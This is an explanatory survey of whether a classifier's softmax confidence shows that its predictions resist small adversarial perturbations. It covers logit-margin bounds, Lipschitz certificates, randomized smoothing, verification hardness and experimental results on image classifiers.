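# Whether a classifier's confidence shows that its predictions are robust to small perturbations

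## What confidence, robustness and verification mean

A classifier is a trained model that sorts inputs into a fixed set of classes, and most classifiers return a probability with the class. Suppose one receives a photograph of a road sign and returns "speed limit 50" with a probability of 0.99. An engineer relying on that output wants to know whether a change across the pixels, too faint to see, could turn it into "speed limit 80". The engineer can't tell this from the 0.99 alone, because that probability applies only to the original photograph and not to all the photographs close to it.

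More than a decade ago, Biggio and co-workers and, independently, Szegedy and co-workers found that small, deliberate changes to an input could make an accurate classifier err, as Brau, Piras and colleagues recount in *Lipschitz Thinking* (2026), a tutorial on provably robust networks. Szegedy's group named the altered inputs adversarial examples. Such changes take little computation to find but rarely arise by chance, so a model can pass many ordinary tests even when adversarial examples surround its test inputs.

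### How a model computes its confidence

The confidence of a prediction is the probability that the classifier assigns to the class it predicts. A neural network ends in a layer that gives each class a raw score, called a logit. The softmax function then turns the K logits z₁, …, z_K into probabilities that add up to 1:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / (exp(z₁) + … + exp(z_K))

The class with the highest logit gets the highest probability, p, and that is the confidence.

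Confidence constrains the logit margin m, the gap between the highest and the second-highest logit, without fixing it. Dividing the top and bottom of the fraction by the exponential of the highest logit gives p = 1/(1 + S), where S is a sum of K − 1 terms, one for each losing class. The largest of these terms belongs to the runner-up and equals exp(−m). So S is at least exp(−m) and at most (K − 1)·exp(−m), and solving for m gives

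ln(p/(1 − p)) ≤ m ≤ ln((K − 1)p/(1 − p))

When p is below 0.5, the left-hand side is negative and gives no information. Athavale, Bartocci and colleagues (2024), in *Verifying Global Two-Safety Properties in Neural Networks with Confidence*, use the same pair of bounds so that a verifier can handle softmax. They write the bounds with the sigmoid function σ(x) = 1/(1 + exp(−x)), and their lower bound has a misprinted sign.

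For p = 0.95, the margin is smallest when the runner-up has all of the remaining 0.05 and largest when the other classes share it equally. The smallest margin is ln 19, about 2.94, however many classes there are. With two classes the largest is also 2.94, so confidence and margin determine each other. With ten classes the largest is ln 171, about 5.14, and with a thousand it is about 9.85. At p = 0.99 with ten classes, the margin can be as small as 4.60. A prediction at 0.95 can therefore have a wider margin than one at 0.99, so confidence and margin can rank the same predictions differently.

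Tree ensembles compute probabilities differently. A decision tree applies to each input a series of threshold tests (such as whether feature 7 is below 0.3) until the input reaches a leaf, which holds a value. Gradient-boosted trees add up the leaf values from all the trees, and with two classes the sign of the sum determines the prediction (Kantchelian, Tygar and Joseph, *Evasion and Hardening of Tree Ensemble Classifiers*, 2015). The probability is usually the sigmoid of that sum. With more classes, the model computes one sum per class and applies softmax. These sums serve as logits, so the bounds above apply unchanged.

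A random forest has no logits. According to documentation quoted in *random forests and multi-class probability*, on the scikit-learn mailing list, the Python library scikit-learn computes a forest's probability for a class as the mean of its trees' probabilities, where a single tree's probability is the fraction of training samples in the leaf that belong to that class. If every leaf holds samples of only one class, this amounts to counting votes, so 95 votes from 100 trees give a confidence of 0.95. In a two-class problem, a perturbation would have to change 45 of those 95 votes to produce a tie. How far the input must move to do that depends on the trees' thresholds, which can't be determined from the vote count.

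### Distances at the input

A perturbation counts as small if its size, measured by a chosen norm, is no more than the perturbation budget, ε. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any single feature. The ℓ2 norm is straight-line distance, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. Kantchelian and colleagues also use ℓ1, the sum of the absolute changes, and ℓ0, the number of features that change.

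The choice of norm affects which perturbations count as small. Take an image of 28 × 28 = 784 pixels with values from 0 to 1. Shifting every pixel by 0.1 is a change of 0.1 in ℓ∞ and 2.8 in ℓ2, while turning one black pixel white is a change of 1 in both. The single-pixel change is therefore larger in ℓ∞ but smaller in ℓ2, so a perturbation budget means little unless its norm is given. In tabular data, one column may hold ages and another incomes, so Athavale and colleagues give each feature its own tolerance.

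A model is locally robust at an input x, for a budget ε, if it assigns every input within distance ε of x the same class as x. The robust radius of x, which some papers call the input margin, is the distance from x to the nearest input that the model classifies differently. No classifier that uses more than one class on a continuous input space can be locally robust everywhere, because some inputs lie right next to a decision boundary. Robustness properties that cover the whole space therefore have to exempt those inputs, and low confidence is one way to identify them.

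Confidence is computed from a classifier's output scores, while the robust radius is a distance in input space. The relation between them depends on how fast the scores change as the input changes. For example, two models with one input feature x, two classes, and logit gaps of 3x and 300x both have their decision boundary at x = 0. The first reaches a confidence of 0.95 at x = 0.98 and the second at x = 0.0098, so predictions with the same confidence have radii that differ by a factor of 100. Confidence can also change while the radius stays the same. Doubling all the logits of a two-class network raises a confidence of 0.95 to 0.997 without moving any decision boundary.

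*When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?* (Kalita and Singh, 2026) relates confidence to robustness with an inequality. A perturbation that changes the logits by a vector Δ can flip the predicted class only if m ≤ √2·‖Δ‖, where m is the margin between the top two logits and ‖Δ‖ is the ℓ2 length of Δ. This is because the runner-up has to gain the whole margin on the winner. One run of the model gives m, but not Δ for perturbations that nobody has tried. Inferring robustness from a confidence score therefore assumes that no perturbation within the budget moves the logits of a confident prediction very far.

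### What an attack and a verifier establish

One of the two direct ways to learn about the robust radius is an attack, which is a search for a perturbation that flips the prediction. If an attack flips the prediction for the road sign at an ℓ∞ distance of 0.03, the radius is at most 0.03, and anyone can confirm this by running the model on the altered photograph. If the attack finds nothing within 0.02, the radius may still be smaller than 0.02, since a better search might have succeeded.

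A verifier is a program that tries to prove that no input within the budget receives a different class. A proof for a budget of 0.02 means that the radius is larger than 0.02, and this proved lower bound is called a certificate. *Robustness Verification of Tree-based Models* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) describes attacks as giving upper bounds on the radius and verifiers as giving lower bounds. For the road sign, the two results together would place the radius between 0.02 and 0.03.

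Brau and colleagues call a verifier complete if it returns a counterexample whenever the prediction is not robust. Given enough time, a complete verifier settles every case, and a user can narrow down the radius by running it with larger and smaller perturbation budgets. An incomplete verifier may return "unknown". It typically replaces the set of outputs the model can reach with a simpler set that contains it. If the simpler set contains no flip, neither does the real one, but a flip in the simpler set may be an artefact of the simplification. In practice, complete verifiers run under a time limit, so they also leave some cases undecided.

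A failed attack does not prove that a classifier is robust. *Adversarial Robustness Is Not Zero-Day Generalization* (2026) evaluates detectors of malicious network traffic. Under an attack that queries the model and alters one feature at a time, a random forest still detected 99.8% of the altered malicious traffic, and an XGBoost boosted-tree model detected 99.3%. But the attack tries only the two ends of each feature's permitted range, so it could miss thresholds in between. The researchers therefore also gave the exact problem to an optimisation solver, which found 55 genuine evasions and left 49 cases undecided. The solver's results largely confirmed the high robustness measured under the attack, which the attack alone could not do. The researchers suspect, but have not checked, that many of the trees' splits use features that the attacker was not allowed to change.

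### Why exact verification is hard

Many neural networks consist largely of ReLU nodes, which pass a positive value on unchanged and replace a negative one with 0. Each node is thus either active or inactive. Once the state of every node is fixed, the network is a linear function, and the search for a small perturbation that changes the prediction becomes a linear program, which computers can solve quickly. But there can be too many combinations of states to check one by one. The prototype networks for aircraft collision avoidance in *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) have 300 ReLU nodes each, which allows up to 2³⁰⁰ combinations, or about 10⁹⁰. The Reluplex algorithm postpones the choice between active and inactive for as long as it can, and for many nodes it never has to choose.

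No known method always avoids the explosion in the number of cases. Katz and colleagues proved that the problem is NP-complete, which means that a proposed solution can be checked quickly, but an algorithm that always found one quickly would also give fast algorithms for thousands of other problems that have none known. Here the proposed solution can be just a list of the active nodes, because a linear program can then check it, as Wurm notes in *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems* (2026). Strictly, the NP-complete problem is finding a violation. *Iterated Narrow Networks* (2026) classes the complementary problem, proving that no violation exists, as coNP-complete. In practice too, a flipped prediction has a short demonstration, while a proof of robustness may have to rule out an enormous number of cases.

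Kantchelian and colleagues prove that finding an input to which a tree ensemble gives a positive score is as hard as 3-SAT, the standard hard problem of finding truth values that satisfy a list of clauses such as "A or not B or C". Their proof turns each clause into a small tree that tests its three variables. The leaf reached when the clause is false has a value of minus the number of clauses, and every other leaf has a value of 1. With 13 clauses, an input that satisfies them all scores 13 in total, and an input that violates any of them scores at most 12 − 13 = −1. So an input gets a positive score only if it satisfies every clause. The difficulty comes from combining trees, since Chen and colleagues can verify a single tree in time proportional to its size.

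These are worst-case results, but two recent papers show that the difficulty is not easily avoided. *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* (2025) shows that having few inputs does not make verification easy in general. Under standard assumptions, no algorithm can limit the faster-than-polynomial growth in its running time to the number of inputs while staying polynomial, with a fixed exponent, in the size of the network. Soltanalian (2026), in *Random Parameter Noise Does Not Make Exact ReLU Verification Easy*, adds random noise to every weight, which should disrupt any contrived network that depends on exact weights, and proves that some networks remain hard to verify on average over the noise. Soltanalian also states that the theorem does not show that typical trained networks are hard to verify.

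*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports that the winning tool, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track. One contributor also ran it on 60,000 robustness checks of six image classifiers trained with methods designed to make certification possible. With a limit of 1,000 seconds per check, 2,994 checks (5%) ended without an answer, and for one network the share was 14%.

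When a verifier leaves some cases undecided, the share of robust predictions is known only as a range. One of the six networks classifies 83.5% of its test images correctly, and for 66.0% the prediction is both correct and proved robust to an ℓ∞ change of 2/255, two steps on the usual 0-to-255 pixel scale. Verification timed out on another 6.6%, so the true share of correct and robust predictions is between 66.0% and 72.6%. Rounding adds a smaller uncertainty. Many verifiers analyze models as if they computed with exact real numbers, but models run in finite-precision arithmetic. Ladner and colleagues warn that a counterexample very close to a boundary may count as valid or invalid depending on numerical details.

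### Correct, easy to flip, or already altered

People often judge a confidence score by its calibration, which is how closely confidence matches accuracy on average. In a calibrated model, about 90% of the predictions made at 0.9 confidence are correct. Calibration describes a whole population of inputs, so it doesn't show how the model behaves near any one of them. For example, a model that predicts "no rain" at 0.7 confidence every day, in a town where it rains on 30% of days, is perfectly calibrated. Because it ignores its input, no perturbation can change its predictions, even though 30% of them are wrong.

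Local robustness compares a model's output at one input with its output at nearby inputs, to see whether a small change can flip the prediction. Unlike correctness, it doesn't depend on the input's true class. Brau and colleagues point out that if a model is confidently wrong, a robustness certificate guarantees only that it stays wrong throughout the certified neighbourhood.

Neither high confidence nor a large robust radius shows that an input is unaltered. An attacker who has altered the road sign photograph enough to change the predicted class can keep altering it until the classifier gives the wrong class a probability of 0.99. The photograph may then be far from any decision boundary and have a large robust radius.

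A score can do well on one of these questions and badly on another. Kalita and Singh compared softmax confidence with a score based on how stable a prediction is under mild changes such as blur and small rotations. On unaltered images, confidence detected errors better than the stability score in every model family they tested. They measured how well each score detected attacked images by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen clean image scores higher than a randomly chosen attacked one. Guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5. At an attack budget of 2/255, the stability score reached 0.83 and confidence 0.37. Confidence did worse than guessing because attacked images tended to receive higher confidence than clean ones.

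There are three views on whether a classifier's confidence shows that small perturbations won't flip its prediction. The first is that it does, because an input classified with high confidence lies well inside its class, and small changes leave it there. The second is that confidence and robustness are separate properties, so a high probability is no evidence about flips until someone has tested or proved robustness directly. The third is that users can trust confidence only above a threshold for which a verifier has proved, over the whole input space, that no perturbation within the budget flips a prediction with confidence above that threshold.

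## The case that confident predictions resist small changes

On the boundary between two classes, both have the same probability, so neither can exceed 0.5. Because a neural network's probabilities change continuously with its input, any path from an input classified at 0.99 to an input of another class must cross a point where the confidence is 0.5 or lower. If confidence falls gradually along such paths, the first input is far from the boundary, and a small change can't flip its prediction.

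This reasoning holds exactly for a linear classifier with two classes. The logit gap is w·x + b, where w is the weight vector and b is a constant, and the ℓ2 distance from x to the decision boundary is the size of that gap divided by the length of w. If w has length 10, every prediction with 0.99 confidence has a gap of 4.60 and a robust radius of 0.46, and every more confident prediction has a larger radius.

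In *FragileFlow*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) base a training method for language and vision-language models on the same intuition. The method penalises probability given to wrong options most heavily where the correct option has only a small lead, because a small further shift could flip the prediction. Raw logit margins vary across models and tasks, so they set the range of margins treated as vulnerable separately for each setting, using margins measured on held-out perturbed examples.

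### From a logit margin to a guaranteed distance

A Lipschitz constant limits how fast a network's logits can change as its input changes. A network has Lipschitz constant L if the ℓ2 distance between the logit vectors of any two inputs is at most L times the ℓ2 distance between the inputs. Tsuzuku, Sato and Sugiyama (2018), in *Lipschitz-Margin Training*, used such a constant to turn a logit margin into a robustness certificate.

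Suppose class A wins at x with a margin m over the runner-up, and let B be any other class. A perturbation of ℓ2 length at most ε changes the logits by a vector Δ, whose entries for A and B are Δ_A and Δ_B. The proof takes four steps:

1. Before the perturbation, A leads B by at least m. Afterwards, A leads by at least m + Δ_A − Δ_B, which is no less than m − (|Δ_A| + |Δ_B|).
2. For any two numbers a and b, (a + b)² is at most 2(a² + b²), because the difference between the two sides is (a − b)². So |Δ_A| + |Δ_B| is at most √2 times the square root of Δ_A² + Δ_B², and therefore at most √2·‖Δ‖.
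3. By the definition of L, ‖Δ‖ is at most L·ε.
4. A's lead after the perturbation is therefore at least m − √2·L·ε. If m > √2·L·ε, A still beats B, and B could have been any class.

The first two steps prove the inequality that Kalita and Singh use to relate confidence to robustness. They point out that the factor √2 can't be reduced, because a perturbation might lower the winner's logit and raise the runner-up's by the same amount while leaving the others unchanged. Brau and colleagues give the general formula for other norms, in which √2 becomes 2 when both the perturbation and the change in the logits are measured in ℓ∞.

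Dividing the margin by √2·L gives a certified radius. The certificate also translates into a confidence. With any number of classes, a prediction with confidence p has a margin of at least ln(p/(1 − p)), so no perturbation within ε can flip it if

p > 1/(1 + exp(−√2·L·ε))

With two classes and ε = 0.1, the margin must exceed 1.41 if L = 10, which corresponds to a confidence of about 0.80. If L = 100, the margin must exceed 14.1 and the confidence 0.999999. A prediction with a confidence of 0.99 would be safe in the first network, but in the second the certificate would cover it only up to a distance of 0.03.

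The proof uses logits because probabilities flatten out as they approach 1. Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan (2026), in *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning*, prove that softmax has a Lipschitz constant of 1/2, so if a network's logits have constant L, its probabilities have a constant of at most L/2. The same proof also works on the probabilities, and gives a valid radius of √2/L times the gap between the top two. But that gap can't exceed 1, so the radius can't exceed √2/L, however confident the prediction. With L = 10, two classes and a confidence of 0.99, the proof certifies a radius of 0.14 using probabilities and 0.32 using logits.

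Rescaling the logits changes the confidence but not the certified radius, because the margin m and the Lipschitz constant L change by the same factor. *LiST* (Chiron, Mamalet and colleagues, 2026) shows this for temperature scaling, a common way to calibrate a trained network by dividing all its logits by one number. Temperature scaling can make the network's confidence match its accuracy without making it more robust.

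### Networks with a known constant

The product of the layers' Lipschitz constants is an upper bound on the constant for the whole network. A linear layer's constant is the most that its weight matrix can stretch a vector, and ReLU's is 1. If no layer can stretch a vector, the whole network has L = 1, and a user can get a certificate by running the network once and dividing the margin by √2, without needing a verifier to search for counterexamples.

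Brau and colleagues describe three ways to control the layers. Designers can add a training penalty that pulls each weight matrix towards an orthogonal one, which preserves all lengths, though the result may be only approximately orthogonal. They can pass freely trained parameters through a formula that always produces an admissible matrix. Or they can restrict training updates to move only between orthogonal matrices. The network also needs large margins, since a network with L = 1 and tiny margins gives correct but useless certificates. To encourage large margins, designers commonly subtract about √2·L·ε from the correct class's logit during training, so that the loss is low only if the original logit exceeds the others by more than the certificate requires.

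Chiron and colleagues trained such networks with different values of L on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes. They counted the test images that each network classified correctly with a certified ℓ2 radius of at least 36/255, or about 0.14. A perturbation of that size is small. If it is spread evenly over the 3,072 values in an image, each changes by less than one step on the 0-to-255 scale. They also attacked the networks with perturbations of up to 0.5. In the table, average confidence is the accuracy plus the signed calibration error that they report.

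| L | Accuracy | Average confidence | Correct and certified at 0.14 | Correct under attack at 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 63.1% | 40.1% | 55.9% | 47.5% |
| 4 | 78.2% | 64.7% | 62.1% | 51.8% |
| 16 | 85.5% | 82.3% | 47.2% | 46.1% |
| 32 | 86.7% | 88.2% | 30.8% | 41.9% |
| 128 | 88.6% | 94.1% | 0.8% | 32.8% |

The most confident network has almost no certificates, while the least confident has many. With L = 1, a margin of 0.20 certifies a radius of 0.14, and in a ten-class problem a prediction can have that margin at a confidence of only 0.12. Confidence therefore can't be used to compare the robustness of networks with different values of L. The certificates understate robustness. With L = 128, almost a third of the images withstood an attack with more than three times the certified budget, although a stronger attack might have changed some of their predictions.

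A designer can also choose L so that the confidence score is calibrated and still comes with a robustness guarantee, though this lowers accuracy. Chiron and colleagues' method lowers L when the network is overconfident and raises it when the network is underconfident. L settled at about 34.7, with an average calibration error of 0.8 percentage points. At that value, the formula above certifies every prediction with a confidence over 0.9991 against changes of 36/255. This network classified 86.6% of test images correctly, and 34.5% were both correct and certified. A larger offset in the training loss raised the certified share to 63.1% and kept the calibration error near one percentage point, but accuracy fell to 76.9%.

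*LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) scaled the approach up to two billion parameters. On CIFAR-10, its best network classifies 92.7% of test images correctly, and 81.7% are both correct and certified for a perturbation budget of 36/255. The 2021 networks in the paper's comparison certified 61% to 63%. Part of the gain comes from adding artificially generated training images; without them, the best certified share is 73.2%. On ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, accuracy is 57.0% and the certified share is 41.2%. For a budget of 1, about seven times larger, a separately trained network reached 41.0% accuracy and certified 22.4%. The guarantees now extend to large problems, but mostly for small perturbations, and many correct predictions still have no certificate.

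The certificates also depend on a correct value of L and on the computer's arithmetic. Brau and colleagues warn that power iteration, a common way to estimate how far a matrix can stretch a vector, approaches the answer from below, so stopping it early understates L and overstates the radius. *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (Murray, 2026) examines rounding errors. For three normally trained networks, a search within the standard perturbation limit found no counterexample to any test image's certificate. Murray then altered a digit-recognition network by adding a million to every value in its last hidden layer and subtracting the effect again in the output layer. In exact arithmetic this changes almost nothing, and a formally verified certifier still certified 9,549 of 10,000 test images. But rounding errors had grown so large that the search found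 counterexamples to 24 of those certificates. Murray's own certifier adds a proved bound on the rounding error and rejects the false certificates. Without such a bound, a user can't rely on certificates for a network whose weights came from an untrusted supplier.

### Votes over noisy copies

Randomized smoothing obtains a bound without constraining the network's layers. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, start from any base classifier and add Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every feature of the input. The smoothed classifier returns the class that the base classifier chooses most often across such noisy copies. Let p be the probability that the base classifier chooses the winning class on a noisy copy. If p is above 0.5, no perturbation shorter than

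σ·Φ⁻¹(p)

in ℓ2 can change the smoothed prediction. Here Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution, so Φ⁻¹(0.90) = 1.28 means that a standard normal variable falls below 1.28 with a probability of 0.90.

The radius is based on the worst way the base classifier could behave. A perturbation of length r moves the whole cloud of noisy copies by r. The inputs that the base classifier assigns to the winning class form a region containing a share p of the original cloud, and the smoothed prediction stays the same if that region contains more than half of the moved cloud. The region loses the most if it consists of the points whose density falls by the largest factor when the cloud moves. For Gaussian noise, those are the points farthest back along the direction of movement, so the worst-case region is everything behind a flat boundary perpendicular to the movement.

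For the region to hold a share p of the original cloud, the wall must be σ·Φ⁻¹(p) ahead of x. Moving the cloud a distance r toward the wall reduces the region's share to Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − r/σ), which is above one half as long as r < σ·Φ⁻¹(p). Any other base classifier with the same p keeps at least this share after a move of the same length, so the guarantee needs no assumption about the base classifier. The guarantee can't be improved using p alone, because a base classifier with exactly such a wall is possible.

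With σ = 0.25, a vote share of 0.90 gives a radius of 0.25 × 1.28 = 0.32, and a vote share of 0.99 gives 0.25 × 2.33 = 0.58. A higher vote share therefore provably gives a larger guaranteed radius. But the vote share p is different from the base network's softmax confidence. A network that gives the same class a probability of 0.51 on every noisy copy has a vote share of 1 for that class. Another network may give a class 0.99 on the clean photograph but choose it on only half of the noisy copies, which gives no certificate.

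Brau and colleagues explain how smoothing fits the Lipschitz argument. Whatever the base classifier, the noise ensures that the transformed vote share Φ⁻¹(p) changes by at most 1/σ per unit of distance, a known limit that the base network lacks. With σ = 0.25, the limit is 4 per unit, so a value of 2.33 can't fall to zero within a distance of 0.58.

Nobody can compute p exactly for a neural network, so Cohen and colleagues estimate it from 100,000 noisy copies of each image. They use a lower bound on p that leaves at most a 0.1% chance of a false certificate, and the procedure abstains if the bound is not above 0.5. The number of copies limits the radius they can certify. Even if all 100,000 copies get the same label, the lower bound on p is 0.99993, which certifies a radius of about 0.95 at σ = 0.25. On a sample of 500 ImageNet images, 49% were classified correctly and certified at a radius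 of 0.5, and 37% at a radius of 1.

That 37% is well above the 22.4% that Hu and colleagues reached seven years later at the same radius with a Lipschitz-constrained network. Hu and colleagues object that even a 0.1% chance of error is too high where a guarantee has to be absolute, and that smoothing takes too much computation. According to *RRISE* (2026), certifying the 50,000 ImageNet test images with Cohen and colleagues' method takes over 1,500 GPU-hours.

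Smoothing is also hard to add to a network that is already in use. The theorem holds for any base classifier, but the radius is large only if the votes agree, and a network trained only on clean images may classify noisy copies of the same image differently. Cohen and colleagues therefore train the base network on noisy images. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) shows that certified accuracy drops sharply on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet without this step. The certificate also applies only to the vote, so a prediction made by running the base network once on the clean image has no guarantee.

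### Classifiers without a usable bound

A network built from standard layers other than attention also has a Lipschitz constant, but ordinary training leaves its value unknown. Computing it exactly is NP-hard, and the product of the layers' constants, which is an upper bound, can be far too large. In *Some Fundamental Aspects about Lipschitz Continuity of Neural Networks*, Khromov and Singh (2023) compared this product with the steepest slope they could find near training images. For ResNet-50, a widely used image classifier, the product was about 40 orders of magnitude larger. A certificate based on it would require a margin that no real prediction has. The steepest slope they found is probably much closer to the true constant, but it can't support a certificate because the network may be steeper elsewhere.

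Tsuzuku and colleagues measured the sources of the certificate's looseness in one ordinarily trained network. The computed bound on L was about 40 times the largest slope they found. When they used that slope instead of the bound, the estimated radius was within a factor of about two of the smallest perturbation that an attack needed. Most of the looseness in that network therefore came from the difficulty of computing L, and margins divided by the true L would have been a fair guide to robustness.

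Without a bound on how fast a network's output changes, a large margin can disappear over a very short distance. Brau and colleagues found that a standard ResNet-56 had a margin of 10.2 on one CIFAR-10 image, which with ten classes means a confidence of at least 0.9996. The margin fell to zero within an ℓ2 distance of about 0.07. For the same image, a Lipschitz-constrained network had a certified radius of about 0.24. Khromov and Singh's experiment with a small two-dimensional problem suggests how a large margin can disappear so quickly. Their network's output changed fastest close to the decision boundary, so confidence could stay high most of the way to the boundary and then drop steeply.

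The usual form of attention in transformers has no finite Lipschitz constant over unrestricted inputs. Brau and colleagues know of no transformer certified at radii comparable to those of convolutional networks.

In ordinary networks, the logit margin may still give evidence of robustness, though not a proof. Even when L is unknown, the margin might rank predictions in the same order as their robust radii, a property called margin consistency. Kalita and Singh set a margin threshold from logit changes measured on held-out images. This threshold limits how often a chosen set of mild changes flips a certified prediction, but it doesn't cover every perturbation within a budget.

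Tree ensembles have no Lipschitz constant, because their scores jump by a fixed amount when a feature crosses a threshold, however small the change in that feature. Smoothing could still certify a vote over noisy copies of a tree ensemble's input, since the theorem allows any base classifier, but the guarantee would not apply to the ensemble's own confidence.

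## The case that confidence and robustness are separate

A logit margin guarantees a minimum distance to the decision boundary only when combined with a limit on how fast the logits change with the input, and a confidence score contains no information about that limit. On this view, a confidence of 0.95 is therefore not enough to tell whether the nearest decision boundary is close or far away.

Logistic regression, which applies the sigmoid function to a linear score, shows why confidence and robustness are separate. With a single feature x, the score, or logit, is wx + b. A prediction at 0.95 has a logit of 2.94, so its distance from the decision boundary is 2.94/|w|, which is 2.94 if the weight is 1 and 0.029 if the weight is 100. If the feature is the brightness of a pixel, from 0 to 1, no possible change to the pixel could flip the prediction with a weight of 1, while eight steps on the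 0-to-255 scale would be enough with a weight of 100.

A linear classifier with many features can be confident in a prediction that a small perturbation would reverse, even if its weights are small. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, consider a perturbation that shifts every feature by ε in the direction that lowers the predicted class's score. The logit changes by ε times the sum of the absolute weights, so the ℓ∞ robust radius is the logit divided by that sum. For an image of 784 pixels and an average absolute weight of 0.1, the sum is 78.4, and a prediction with 0.95 confidence has a radius of 0.038. For a colour photograph with 150,528 values and the same average weight, the radius is 0.0002. Goodfellow and colleagues trained a logistic regression model to tell handwritten 3s from 7s. Its error rate rose from 1.6% to 99% when the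 researchers shifted each pixel by 0.25.

Asante, Tetteh and colleagues (2026) prove a general version in *Augmentation-Guided Adversarial Training via Local Stability-Based Sample Selection*. For any margin and any steepness, they construct a two-class model with at least that margin at a chosen input and logits that change at least that steeply around it. The margin is A at the input and falls by n per unit of distance in one direction, so the boundary is A/n away. With A = 10 and n = 10,000, the confidence is 0.99995 and the boundary is 0.001 away. The proof establishes that such classifiers exist, but it doesn't establish that training produces them.

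### Changing every confidence and no decision

Temperature scaling, which divides all the logits by the same positive number T, doesn't change any decision or robust radius, but it can change the confidences to almost anything. With two classes, a confidence of 0.95 drops to 0.57 when T = 10 and rises to within one part in a trillion of 1 when T = 0.1.

A developer can build the temperature T into a network by dividing the weights and biases of its last layer by T. Two suppliers could therefore deliver networks that make identical decisions, one with most confidences near 0.6 and the other with most above 0.99. A rule such as "act only on predictions above 0.95" would reject most of the first network's predictions and accept most of the second's, although the two networks are equally robust. An absolute confidence level can't determine a robustness radius unless the model and its temperature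 are also fixed.

An attacker can also change a model's confidence in a single output without changing the output itself. *Vision-Language Model Confidence Is Not a Property of the Answer* (2026) describes such an attack on models that answer questions about images.

### Why training keeps enlarging the logits

Standard training raises confidence even after a model has stopped making mistakes on its training data. The usual loss, cross-entropy, is minus the logarithm of the probability the model gives to the correct class. If a linear classifier already gets every training example right, doubling its weights leaves its decisions unchanged but raises the probability it gives to each example's correct class, which lowers the loss. Doubling the weights again lowers the loss further, so no finite set of weights minimises it.

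*The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* (Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues, 2017) shows that in this situation gradient descent, the standard training procedure, produces a weight vector of approximately ŵ·ln t after t steps. The vector ŵ points in the direction that puts the boundary as far as possible from the nearest training examples. For those examples the logit is about ln t, ignoring a remainder that stays bounded for almost all datasets. This corresponds to a confidence of about 0.99 after 100 steps and 0.9999 after 10,000. Their distance from the boundary approaches a fixed limit, so a classifier trained for 100 steps and one trained for 10,000 could have nearly the same boundary but very different confidences.

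Soudry and colleagues also trained a convolutional network on CIFAR-10 for 4,000 passes through the data. Between passes 50 and 4,000, the norm of the last layer's weights grew from 13.6 to 27.5. The error rate on held-out images fell from 12.4% to 8.9%, but the loss on those images rose from 0.52 to 1.18. They attribute the higher loss to the larger weights, which increase the loss on each remaining mistake because the network makes it with more confidence. Their proof covers only linear classifiers and a few restricted kinds of deep network, and in the experiment they tracked weights and losses, not robust radii. The experiment supports the claim that the length of training affects confidence, but it does not show that longer training makes a network's predictions easier to flip. In the linear case, longer training moves the boundary towards the best available position.

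For logistic regression, Goodfellow and colleagues derive the loss under the worst perturbation by subtracting ε times the sum of the absolute weights from the correct class's logit. Multiplying the weights and bias by a common factor above 1 scales both the logit and the amount subtracted. This lowers the loss on an example only if the logit is larger than the amount subtracted, or equivalently, if the example's ℓ∞ radius exceeds ε. The same scaling lowers the standard loss on every correctly classified example, however close it is to the boundary.

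### Why good calibration does not help

A calibrated classifier can still lack robustness, so calibration does not solve the temperature problem, even though only some temperatures make confidence match accuracy. Robustness depends on the worst input near a given one, but a model usually receives so few adversarial examples that its behaviour on them barely affects its measured calibration.

Suppose every input has two features, which always have the same sign. The large feature is 1 or −1, and the small feature is 0.01 or −0.01. Class A is correct 95% of the time when both are positive, and class B is correct 95% of the time when both are negative. One model uses only the large feature, with a weight of 2.94, and a second model uses only the small feature, with a weight of 294. On every input from this population, the two models predict the same class with a confidence of 0.95, so they are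 perfectly calibrated and equally accurate, and no test on unaltered data could distinguish them. But flipping the first model's prediction takes a change of 1 in the large feature, while flipping the second's takes a change of only 0.01 in the small feature.

### Neural networks whose predictions flip

In the best-known example of a flipped prediction, the ImageNet classifier GoogLeNet labelled a photograph of a panda "panda" with 57.7% confidence. Goodfellow and colleagues then changed each value in the image by 0.007, in the direction they had calculated would increase the network's loss. This change is about one step on the 0-to-255 scale, too small for a person to see. The network labelled the altered image "gibbon" with 99.3% confidence.

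The network's original prediction was not confident, so its flip is weak evidence about predictions made at 0.99. The altered image is better evidence. The network classifies it with 99.3% confidence, but the original photograph, which the network classifies differently, is only 0.007 away. The altered image's robust radius is therefore at most 0.007. This is a counterexample to the claim that high confidence guarantees robustness, although an attacker made the image, and ordinary confident images might have larger radii.

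In networks with standard training, predictions on ordinary images are fragile too. Asante and colleagues attacked image classifiers with projected gradient descent, which repeats small steps like the one in the panda example while keeping the total change within the budget. They compared standard and adversarial training on the same architecture. MNIST consists of handwritten digits, CIFAR-100 has 100 classes of small photographs, and Tiny-ImageNet has 200.

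| Images | Budget | Standard: accuracy | Standard: under attack | Adversarial: accuracy | Adversarial: under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.3 | 99.4% | 0.3% | 98.7% | 93.9% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 83.5% | 0.0% | 73.9% | 36.1% |
| CIFAR-100 | 8/255 | 58.5% | 0.0% | 43.5% | 14.2% |
| Tiny-ImageNet | 8/255 | 44.5% | 0.0% | 37.2% | 8.8% |

At this budget, the attack flipped essentially every correct prediction these networks made, whatever its confidence, so no confidence threshold could have picked out correct predictions that would withstand the attack. The figures for adversarial training are less certain, because a stronger attack might lower them. They still show that the training method strongly affects robustness, even when it lowers ordinary accuracy.

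Predictions with similar confidence can also differ in robustness within one model. *MiniFool* (2025), a study of attacks on classifiers used in physics, compared 100 correctly classified and 100 misclassified particle jets, all with a confidence of at least 87%. The correct predictions were harder to change. This suggests that confidence doesn't fully reflect robustness, but it doesn't show how much is missing, because some of the difference could come from differences in confidence above 87%.

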